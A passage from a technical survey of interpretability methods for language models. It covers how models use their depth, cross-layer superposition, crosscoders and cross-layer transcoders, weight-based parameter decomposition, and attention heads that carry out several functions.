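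To see what extra layers are for, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. They tested only this pair of models. Qwen 3 32B didn't fit the general pattern. Its early layers seem to work separately and accumulate information, until a single layer around number 40 gathers most of it from earlier tokens. An analysis that stopped at the model's midpoint would miss this step.

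Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these tests on Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They report that the share of layers doing more than refinement stays about the same as models grow, and doesn't increase for competition maths or for versions trained to reason at length. But the share depends heavily on the measure used. For the 32B base model on a test of everyday language understanding, it is 69% when measured by the point where layers start to reinforce what is already in the residual stream, and 95% or 97% by two measures of how close the prediction is to its final form. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The trend across sizes is more trustworthy than any single estimate of how much depth is wasted.

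Depth use also varies from token to token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers tend to favour common words, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. When a recalled fact takes several tokens to write, the first token needs more layers than the rest. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same division in most of the protein models it covers. Skipping late layers in these models has little effect on the remaining computation, and the pattern is stronger in larger models, up to 15 billion parameters.

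The architecture doesn't seem to force any of this. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter transformers from scratch on arithmetic alone, and these models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which was already trained on general text, on the same kind of arithmetic, but this changed its use of layers only marginally.

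## Features computed jointly by several layers

Several layers can share a single step of a computation, whereas in composition each layer does a different step. Csordás and colleagues found that the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B hardly depend on each other, and neighbouring layers working in parallel like this could each compute part of the same feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this cross-layer superposition. It is a problem for layer locality because someone who studies one layer at a time sees only part of the feature in each layer and may count each part as a separate feature.

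The residual stream makes this kind of sharing quite natural. Leaving out attention and normalisation, two MLPs in a row compute

$$h_2 = h_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h_0) + \mathrm{MLP}_2\big(h_0 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h_0)\big)$$

Suppose the neurons in the second MLP that help compute a feature don't respond to anything the first MLP added. For this feature, the last term is then $\mathrm{MLP}_2(h_0)$, and the two MLPs act like one MLP with twice as many neurons. Ordinary superposition already spreads features over many neurons, so it could easily spread them over neurons in both layers. This seems most likely when the model has more layers than the computation has steps.

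### Persistence, amplification and joint construction

A feature can appear in several layers without those layers having computed it jointly. For example, a feature could reach a strength of 2 by the end of layer 4 in three ways.

| | Layer 3 adds | Layer 4 adds | Strength after layer 3 | Strength after layer 4 | Final strength if layer 4 can't read layer 3's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
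| Amplification | 1 | 1, in response to layer 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint construction | 1 | 1, from the same earlier input as layer 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A sparse autoencoder trained separately on each layer finds the feature twice in all three cases. Amplification and joint construction also produce the same strengths, so recording activations cannot distinguish them. They differ in the last column, but measuring that difference requires an experiment that cuts only the connection between the two layers.

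We have good reason to expect a lot of amplification, because in many models the residual stream gets exponentially longer from layer to layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) observed this growth in their 18-layer research model in *Circuit Tracing*. Each component divides the residual stream by roughly its length before reading it, so if the length doubles and a feature's strength stays the same, the next component receives the feature at half its former size. A model therefore has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to read it.

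Duplicate features make circuits hard to read. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present in five successive layers, and the MLPs in the third and fourth of those layers build a third feature from them. Autoencoders trained separately on each layer list 13 features (five copies of each of the first two and three of the last), and most of the arrows only connect a feature to its own copy in a later layer. An ideal description would have three features, with one arrow from each of the first two to the third.

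### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one shared list of features for many layers. In the basic version, it reads the activations $h^\ell$ at every layer, computes a single set of feature strengths *f*, and uses them to reconstruct every layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}h^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}f + b^\ell_{\text{dec}}$$

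ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert h^\ell-\hat h^\ell\rVert^2 + \sum_i f_i\sum_\ell \lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is the vector that feature *i* writes at layer $\ell$. The feature has a separate vector for each layer. A crosscoder can therefore treat something as one feature if it is active on the same inputs throughout, even when its direction changes.

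Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers must share a lot of structure. But in the larger training runs, it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. To reduce the computation, they tried restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, but the loss fell steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, and no intermediate width captured most of the benefit.

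Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded in the layers before and after it, often gradually. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong. So the residual stream does not simply carry these features along unchanged. The gradual build-up could come from cross-layer superposition or, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, from one layer computing a feature and the next amplifying it.

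A later result weakens the crosscoder evidence. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders the decoder weights spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average effectively determine whether a given feature is active. The spread of the decoder weights therefore shows where a feature can help with reconstruction, not which layers worked together to compute it.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

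Crosscoders of this kind describe what the residual stream contains at each layer. To trace how one feature leads to another, researchers use transcoders, which imitate MLPs. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads the input of one MLP, activates a few features, and predicts the MLP's output from them. The link between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one is then a product of vectors, with no MLP nonlinearity in between. PLTs duplicate features that several layers amplify or build jointly, but not features that merely persist, because later MLPs don't write those again.

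A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to remove those duplicates too. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}a^{\ell'}$$

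JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. In a PLT, the sum contains only the term $\ell'=\ell$. The training loss is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

where *N* is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and *c* are settings that the researcher picks. $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ is now one long vector, made by joining everything that feature *i* writes, at all layers, end to end.

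Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on their 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The "Dallas" to "Austin" graph came from one of the Haiku CLTs. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a CLT needs 153 decoder matrices, while a set of PLTs needs 17. The largest CLT for this model used 88 features per token on average and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the MLPs outright, the resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 50% of the time. This test excluded easy cases by covering only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. PLTs with the same total number of features did worse.

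To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes" and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the attribution graph reproduces the original output exactly. They compare graphs on three measures. Path length is the average number of links between the prompt's tokens and the output, weighted by influence. The completeness score is the share of the influence on each node that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by how much each node matters to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

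| Measure | CLT, 10 million features | PLTs, 10 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The path lengths appear next to an example graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and the scores next to one for "Examiner interviews are available via", so these figures may describe only those two prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the methods on a larger set of prompts and found that moving from PLTs to CLTs was the biggest single improvement they made.

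Shorter paths probably account for most of the gap in replacement scores. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from features, as with the CLT, a path of 2.3 steps avoids all error nodes about 60% of the time ($0.80^{2.3}$). With the PLTs' 78% and 3.7 steps, this falls to about 40%. Both results are close to the reported scores, although the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. The CLT explains each step only slightly better than the PLTs do, but it has fewer steps to explain. Whether this makes it the better explanation depends on whether the original model takes the extra steps.

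In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, seven features in a row stand for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT reduces this chain to features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read and protects against gaps, because one missing feature in a seven-step chain would stop the analyst from tracing further back. But the PLT graph also shows the Copenhagen features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the CLT is unfaithful here. In perturbation tests, PLTs and CLTs were about equally faithful overall.

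The same ambiguity comes up when Ameisen and colleagues edit features. If a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the original model's layer 3 may have written its part only because it read what layer 2 wrote. Adding the feature's vector at both layers would then count the effect at layer 3 twice. They avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers, which also prevents the edit from having indirect effects within that range.

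### How a CLT can erase a real step

It is hard to check whether a CLT has left out a step in a language model, since nobody knows for certain what steps the model takes. One can check it in a network with hand-set weights. In early 2026 a group of researchers built one that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. The first of its two MLP layers has four neurons:

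$$e_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad e_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad e_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad e_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$o=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4-1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e_1$ and $e_3$ are both 1, so the output is 1. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only $e_1$ is 1, so the output is 0. The network works in two steps, and removing the second-layer neuron stops anything from reaching the output. The second layer reads one set of features and writes a different one, so this is not cross-layer superposition.

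The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated on inputs for which one of the XORs is false, and cancelled the corresponding outputs. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but used a second-layer feature that read the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

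The following formula is a simplified version of this shortcut. It gives the right answer for all 16 inputs in one step:

$$o'=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3)$$

The shortcut stops working for inputs other than +1 and −1. For the input (2, −1, 1, 1), the original network has $e_1=2$ and outputs 1, but the shortcut outputs 0. Someone who used the shortcut to explain the network would predict its behaviour correctly on familiar inputs but wrongly on new ones.

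### Why the shortcut is cheap

The sparsity penalty pushes the CLT toward the lookup table because it rises very little when an active feature writes to more layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Concatenated, these vectors have length $\sqrt4=2$, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty makes the difference much bigger because it levels off near 1. If the penalty for writing to one layer is $\tanh(2)\approx0.964$ (times $\lambda$), then the penalty for writing to all four is $\tanh(4)\approx0.999$. The three additional layers add about 0.035, whereas three additional features would add 2.89.

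Lookup tables need far more features, but the penalty applies to active features, not to dictionary size. Computing the AND of ten XORs in two steps takes 21 neurons, 11 of which are active when the answer is "true". A lookup table needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ detectors for the same inputs, but only one is active at a time, so the table incurs a smaller penalty as long as the dictionary has room for it. A real language model has so many possible inputs that tables of this kind may often be impossible, which would force the CLT to learn some of the intermediate steps.

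The crosscoder's penalty has less of this flaw because it adds up the lengths of the vectors at each layer separately. Lindsey and colleagues noted that joining the vectors first gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features, but they recommended this only where finding layer-specific features isn't important. They also warned that a crosscoder that reads at one layer and writes to later ones would probably give a causal account that differs from how the model actually works.

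### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

If CLTs take this shortcut in language models, their early layers should have more active features than their later ones. The researchers who built the toy network tested this by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small in the same way, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as the later ones. In the PLTs, the number was similar in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from GPT-2 small's activations.

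They then compared publicly available transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on a few dozen prompts, adding up how much the features in each layer contributed to the predicted token. The total grew steadily from layer to layer with PLTs, whereas nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT. This comparison is less well controlled than the one in GPT-2 small because different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder in different ways.

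The resulting explanations can differ widely, as one case study shows. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb features were active in 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of this kind and in none of 20 control prompts, so they aren't specific to the licence. Pushing these features in the negative direction made the model predict "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented.

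The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" feature is connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. On the PLT account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text, whereas on the CLT account it has simply memorised the text. The researchers note that the CLT might be right and the intermediate features might be artefacts of the PLTs, since there is no known circuit to compare them with. However, the steering results are hard to reconcile with pure memorisation, because the verb directions also affect the original model on new text.

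One reader objected that a single layer is enough to compute the toy function, so it hardly matters if the CLT uses one layer. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solves a task, not just to solve it. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but thought that faithfulness requires more than passing it, since two networks could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The first reader also saw the licence example as one missing feature, not proof of a general bias. More case studies would be needed to settle that.

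The researchers also suggested fixing this by measuring the decoder's length separately for each layer and adding up the results, as crosscoders do. But a reader who had tried this in CLTs for Qwen 3 found that it made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that using the length of the concatenated decoder vectors isn't the whole explanation. The levelling-off of the tanh, which this fix leaves in place, may matter more.

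### Better reconstruction and the comparison with neurons

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes how a CLT chooses its active features. Instead of using a penalty, it selects exactly 360 features per token from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base together, so the number can vary by layer. The paper compares this method with a CLT that selects ten features in every layer and with one that uses JumpReLU and a penalty.

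| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Layers compete | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 features each. But layer 3 received 13.8, far more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and layer 36 received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early surplus to the same cause as in the toy network: early features can write to all later layers with little added penalty. Their selection rule may also encourage the surplus, because it ranks features by their activation multiplied by the length of the concatenated decoder vector, which favors features that write to more layers. The better scores show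 that the graphs contain less unexplained error, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't test whether the graphs follow the steps of the original model.

PLTs aren't a reliable standard of comparison either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public PLTs for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many features are close copies of individual neurons. In late layers, these copies typically account for about half or more of all feature activations. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they also account for nearly all of the PLT's faithfulness to the MLP, measured by comparing how the two respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole PLT and the neuron copies alone both scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

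Those other features also depend heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron copies. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, roughly the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Keeping just the most active neurons, with a small learned correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. However, transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases in about 76% of the cases tested, while neurons had them in almost none.

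In a preliminary test on two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that wrote more to other layers tended to resemble individual neurons less (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski think this suggests that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. Another possible explanation is that several layers build these features together, in which case each feature would be spread over many neurons and shouldn't resemble any single one.

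A correct list of features doesn't show how the model's neurons combine them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In a standard crosscoder, the feature that contributes most to a neuron's input on a given token supplies only 30% of the total contribution on average. Keeping only this dominant feature at each of the second layer's neurons preserved 10% of the reconstruction's usefulness to the model. So most of what the MLP does depends on several features at once.

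A penalty on these interactions made the features more independent. The dominant feature's share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and the usefulness of the dominant feature alone rose from 10% to 63%. The shares changed similarly in models of very different sizes. But the reconstructions got worse with depth. They recovered over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's performance but only 13% of the last layer's. The crosscoder was also small, with 1,536 features. The result shows that training can find features that interact less, but it is still unclear whether these are closer to the ones the model uses.

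### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders and crosscoders are separate networks trained to imitate the original, so they can reach the same output in a different way. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this by splitting up the model's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD looks for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any given input. A component can include weights from any number of layers, so the method doesn't assume layer locality.

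APD recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some that were spread over several layers. It is impractical for larger models because each component is as big as the whole model, and the results depend heavily on the training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by using much smaller pieces. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of subcomponents,

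$$W^\ell=\sum_c u^\ell_c\,(v^\ell_c)^\top+\Delta^\ell$$

where each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta^\ell$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A 768-by-3,072 matrix, the size used in GPT-2 small's MLPs, has about 2.4 million entries, but a subcomponent of it needs only 3,840 numbers. The price is that each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix. To describe a mechanism that spans several layers, one has to group the right subcomponents together afterwards.

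In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) were the first to apply this approach to a full language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each subcomponent by some value between *g* and 1 and checks that the model's output stays the same. An unimportant subcomponent can therefore be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1, while a fully important one is left unchanged. VPD tries random values and also searches for the combination that changes the output most.

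Testing combinations is important because components can cancel each other out. If component A raises a logit by 5 and component B lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed both at once would make them look irrelevant. Removing either one alone changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. The same requirement should rule out the CLT's shortcut in the XOR network. The decomposition has to include the second-layer neuron's weights, and they can't count as unimportant when the answer is "true", because the network can't produce that answer without them.

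Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that VPD split the model's 28 million non-embedding weights into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 6,500 to 7,000 were ever active, and this number hardly changed when the researchers allowed half as many subcomponents or up to four times as many. The number of active PLT and CLT features, by contrast, grew with the size of the dictionary. This favours VPD, because the number of mechanisms in a model shouldn't depend on the tool used to count them. Braun and colleagues also found subcomponents that span several attention heads, and they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning worked better when limited to a single subcomponent associated only with German.

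The decomposition still fails its own strictest test, because a 320-step search can find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal drastically changes the output. A participant in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* pointed out that the method would also have trouble separating mechanisms in the same layer that are all active on nearly every token. The model is also small, with less than a thirtieth as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. According to Shi and colleagues, no outside group has yet audited the results.

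Braun and colleagues provide a way to cluster subcomponents from different matrices into larger components, but they rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. Their graphs show how subcomponents in different layers influence each other, but the clearest examples of a single component that spans several layers are still in APD's toy models.

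## Attention heads as the unit of analysis

Braun and colleagues decomposed the weights of a small language model and found that some of the resulting pieces spanned several attention heads. Most circuit analysis cannot represent such pieces because it treats each head as one unit with one function.

Heads are still a natural place to start. There are few enough to test one by one, and because the softmax is computed separately for each head, each has its own attention pattern that researchers can look at directly. But training only rewards good predictions, so a head need not have a single function.

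### Behaviours that a few heads carry out

Induction comes closest to the ideal. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) used path patching to measure how much each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M contributes to induction. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, and the next highest, head 4.6, scored only 0.89. Most others scored between −0.3 and 0.3, but three heads worked against induction, with scores of about −1.

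Many models have several induction heads, and these can specialise rather than duplicate each other. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found this in the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Both heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text, but head 5.5 does so after a single matching token, while head 5.1 mostly requires two or more. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1 put less than 0.3 of its attention on the correct token after a short match and more than 0.7 after a long one. Head 5.5 already put 0.7 there after a short match. Kissane and colleagues also took long matches from ordinary text and changed one token so that only a short match remained. Head 5.1's attention to the correct token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

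Some heads that look erratic are also doing induction, but they match something other than tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for viewing what a head does across a large sample of text, and uses it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched the vowel sounds at the ends of the lines, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

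### One head with several jobs

Such tidy heads seem to be a minority. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end. Each feature's decoder vector $d_i$ therefore consists of one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

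For each head in GPT-2 small, they inspected the ten features to which it contributed the largest share. In only 14 of the 144 heads were all ten closely related, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. The estimate is rough because it relies on human judgement, and a pattern that unites ten features can be easy to miss. They confirmed one case without using autoencoders. Head 10.2 copies digits from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web links. On both tasks, ablating it affected the model's prediction error more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

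Luger and colleagues found a particularly clear example of one head with several functions in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had described the head as helping to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also joins up years and long words that the tokenizer has split. In "1776", for example, it attends from "776" to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into three separate clusters, one for each function. Luger and colleagues couldn't tell from the attention patterns which years the head joins up, but when they varied the year, they found that it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

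A head can do two jobs on the same prompt. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads attend to the subject and retrieve facts about it, such as its location in Italy. Others attend to the relation ("is in the country of") and promote countries in general. Mixed heads do both. Direct logit attribution normally gives one number per head, which would hide the two roles. But a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues split that number by position. They call a head mixed if neither the subject nor the relation contributes more than ten times as much as the other.

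A neuron with several meanings is harder to untangle than a head with several jobs. As Luger and colleagues point out, a neuron writes to only one direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to determine which meaning applies. A head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 independent directions. If it writes the result of each job to a different direction, later layers can distinguish the results without using other heads, and one could split the head into several simpler heads that together reproduce its output. Nobody has yet done this for the line-width head, and Luger and colleagues don't know whether it would be enough.

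### Narrow datasets and ordinary text

A head studied on one task sometimes has a single job that is broader than that task. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known for its role in answering multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions in the text on which it was most active. The head seems to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text, such as the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. It attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant and copies it.

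Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one job, although the features involved differ from case to case. Its key matrix maps the various "relevant content" features close together, and its activations form one continuous cloud instead of clusters. The researchers checked only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description of the job precise enough to test on the rest.

A third head shows how a narrow dataset can produce a rule that is correct but incomplete. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, when one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary text. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the unrelated word "a". The passage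 was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was still reacting to a mismatch between places. Someone looking at this head alone, or only at the words it attends to, couldn't have discovered this.

### Three tasks in two heads

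Several heads can also perform one function together. Researchers call this attention superposition when each head contributes to several functions at once. The following example adapts a scheme from *Gated Attention Blocks*.

Suppose a model has to learn the phrases "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps", where any number of words can fill the gap. Patterns like these are called skip-trigrams. To predict "mind", a head at the word "in" can attend back to "keep" and write a vector that promotes "mind". But the head's OV circuit takes only the attended word as input. If the head attends only to "keep", it writes the same vector whether the current word is "in", "at" or "under", so it can't promote a different ending for each phrase.

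Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit of "mind", −4 to "bay" and 2 to "wraps" whenever it attends to "keep". When head B attends to "keep", it adds −4, 4 and 2 to the same logits. A head that doesn't attend to "keep" adds nothing.

| Current word | Heads attending to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | A | 4 | −4 | 2 | mind |
| at | B | −4 | 4 | 2 | bay |
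| under | A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 | wraps |

Neither head promotes "wraps" most strongly. The model predicts it only because the heads cancel each other's contributions to "mind" and "bay". Labelling each head by its largest effect would give a "mind" head and a "bay" head and miss the third task. Ablation would also be misleading, because without head A the model completes "keep … under" with "bay", which makes head A's function look like suppressing "bay".

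### What the toy models show

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports the first experiments of this kind. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. These skip-trigrams all began with the same token, like "keep" in the example. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads.

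Two months later, the researchers were no longer sure that this was superposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes an exact solution that handles many such patterns with only two heads. The first head attends to the current word and promotes the ending that would be right if "keep" had appeared. The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current word and cancels what the first head wrote. Together, the two heads promote the ending only when "keep" has appeared, so having more patterns than heads doesn't prove that the model is short of heads. However, the heads in the models they trained didn't divide the work this neatly, and each handled a share of the patterns.

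Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, used a task that requires information from two places. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, each numbered from 1 to 4, and the model has to give a different answer for each of the ten possible pairs. One of the model's two heads learned to attend to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other follows the reverse order.

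If the signals are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 had been present, so it promotes every pair containing 3 except (2, 3). The second head attends to 4 and promotes every pair containing 4 except (1, 4). The only pair that both heads promote is (3, 4). Each head's output therefore depends on the absence of another signal, which an attention map doesn't show.

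In the online discussion, a reader pointed out a simpler solution with a single head. The head attends equally to both signals, and each signal promotes all the pairs that contain it, so the correct pair is promoted twice. Greenspan and Wynroe had already noticed that one head was enough if it had at least four dimensions. The objection is about the definition of superposition, which strictly requires a model to have more things to compute than it has room for. Spreading one computation over two heads doesn't meet that definition, even if the heads can't be interpreted separately. One of the two researchers later agreed. They also found that two heads with one dimension each solve the task perfectly, and the simple solution isn't available in that case.

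Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with two attention heads, trained to reproduce the combined effect of five artificial heads with random attention patterns and OV matrices. The model arranged the five heads in a regular geometric pattern, much like the overlapping features in earlier toy models of superposition. This tended to happen only when the OV matrices were sparse, with most entries zero. The experiment shows that heads can be compressed in this way, but it can't show that language models do so, because the researchers supplied the five heads and their attention patterns themselves.

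*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) provides a somewhat more natural case. They trained a two-layer transformer to label images from 12,800 classes. Its second layer, which has eight heads, learned a skip-trigram for each class. The heads looked alike on average but behaved differently on individual images. Singh and colleagues suspect superposition, but their evidence is preliminary.

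*Gated Attention Blocks* also proposes a remedy, which is to train a replacement layer with twice as many heads and penalise it when several heads carry information between the same two positions. In a four-head model that had learned five skip-trigrams, one skip-trigram depended on all four heads. In the replacement layer, each skip-trigram had its own separate head. The method has only worked on toy models so far, and it doesn't handle computations shared between layers.

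### Multitoken transcoders

To look for attention superposition in a real language model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, developed multitoken transcoders. These extend the transcoders used for MLPs so that features can move between token positions. An encoder computes the strength $a_{f,j}$ of each feature *f* at each position *j*. The transcoder then moves the features using the attention patterns $A^h$ of the model's own heads, and writes at position *i*

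$$\sum_f d_f \sum_{j\le i}\Big(w_{f,0}\,\delta_{ij}+\sum_h w_{f,h}\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\,a_{f,j}$$

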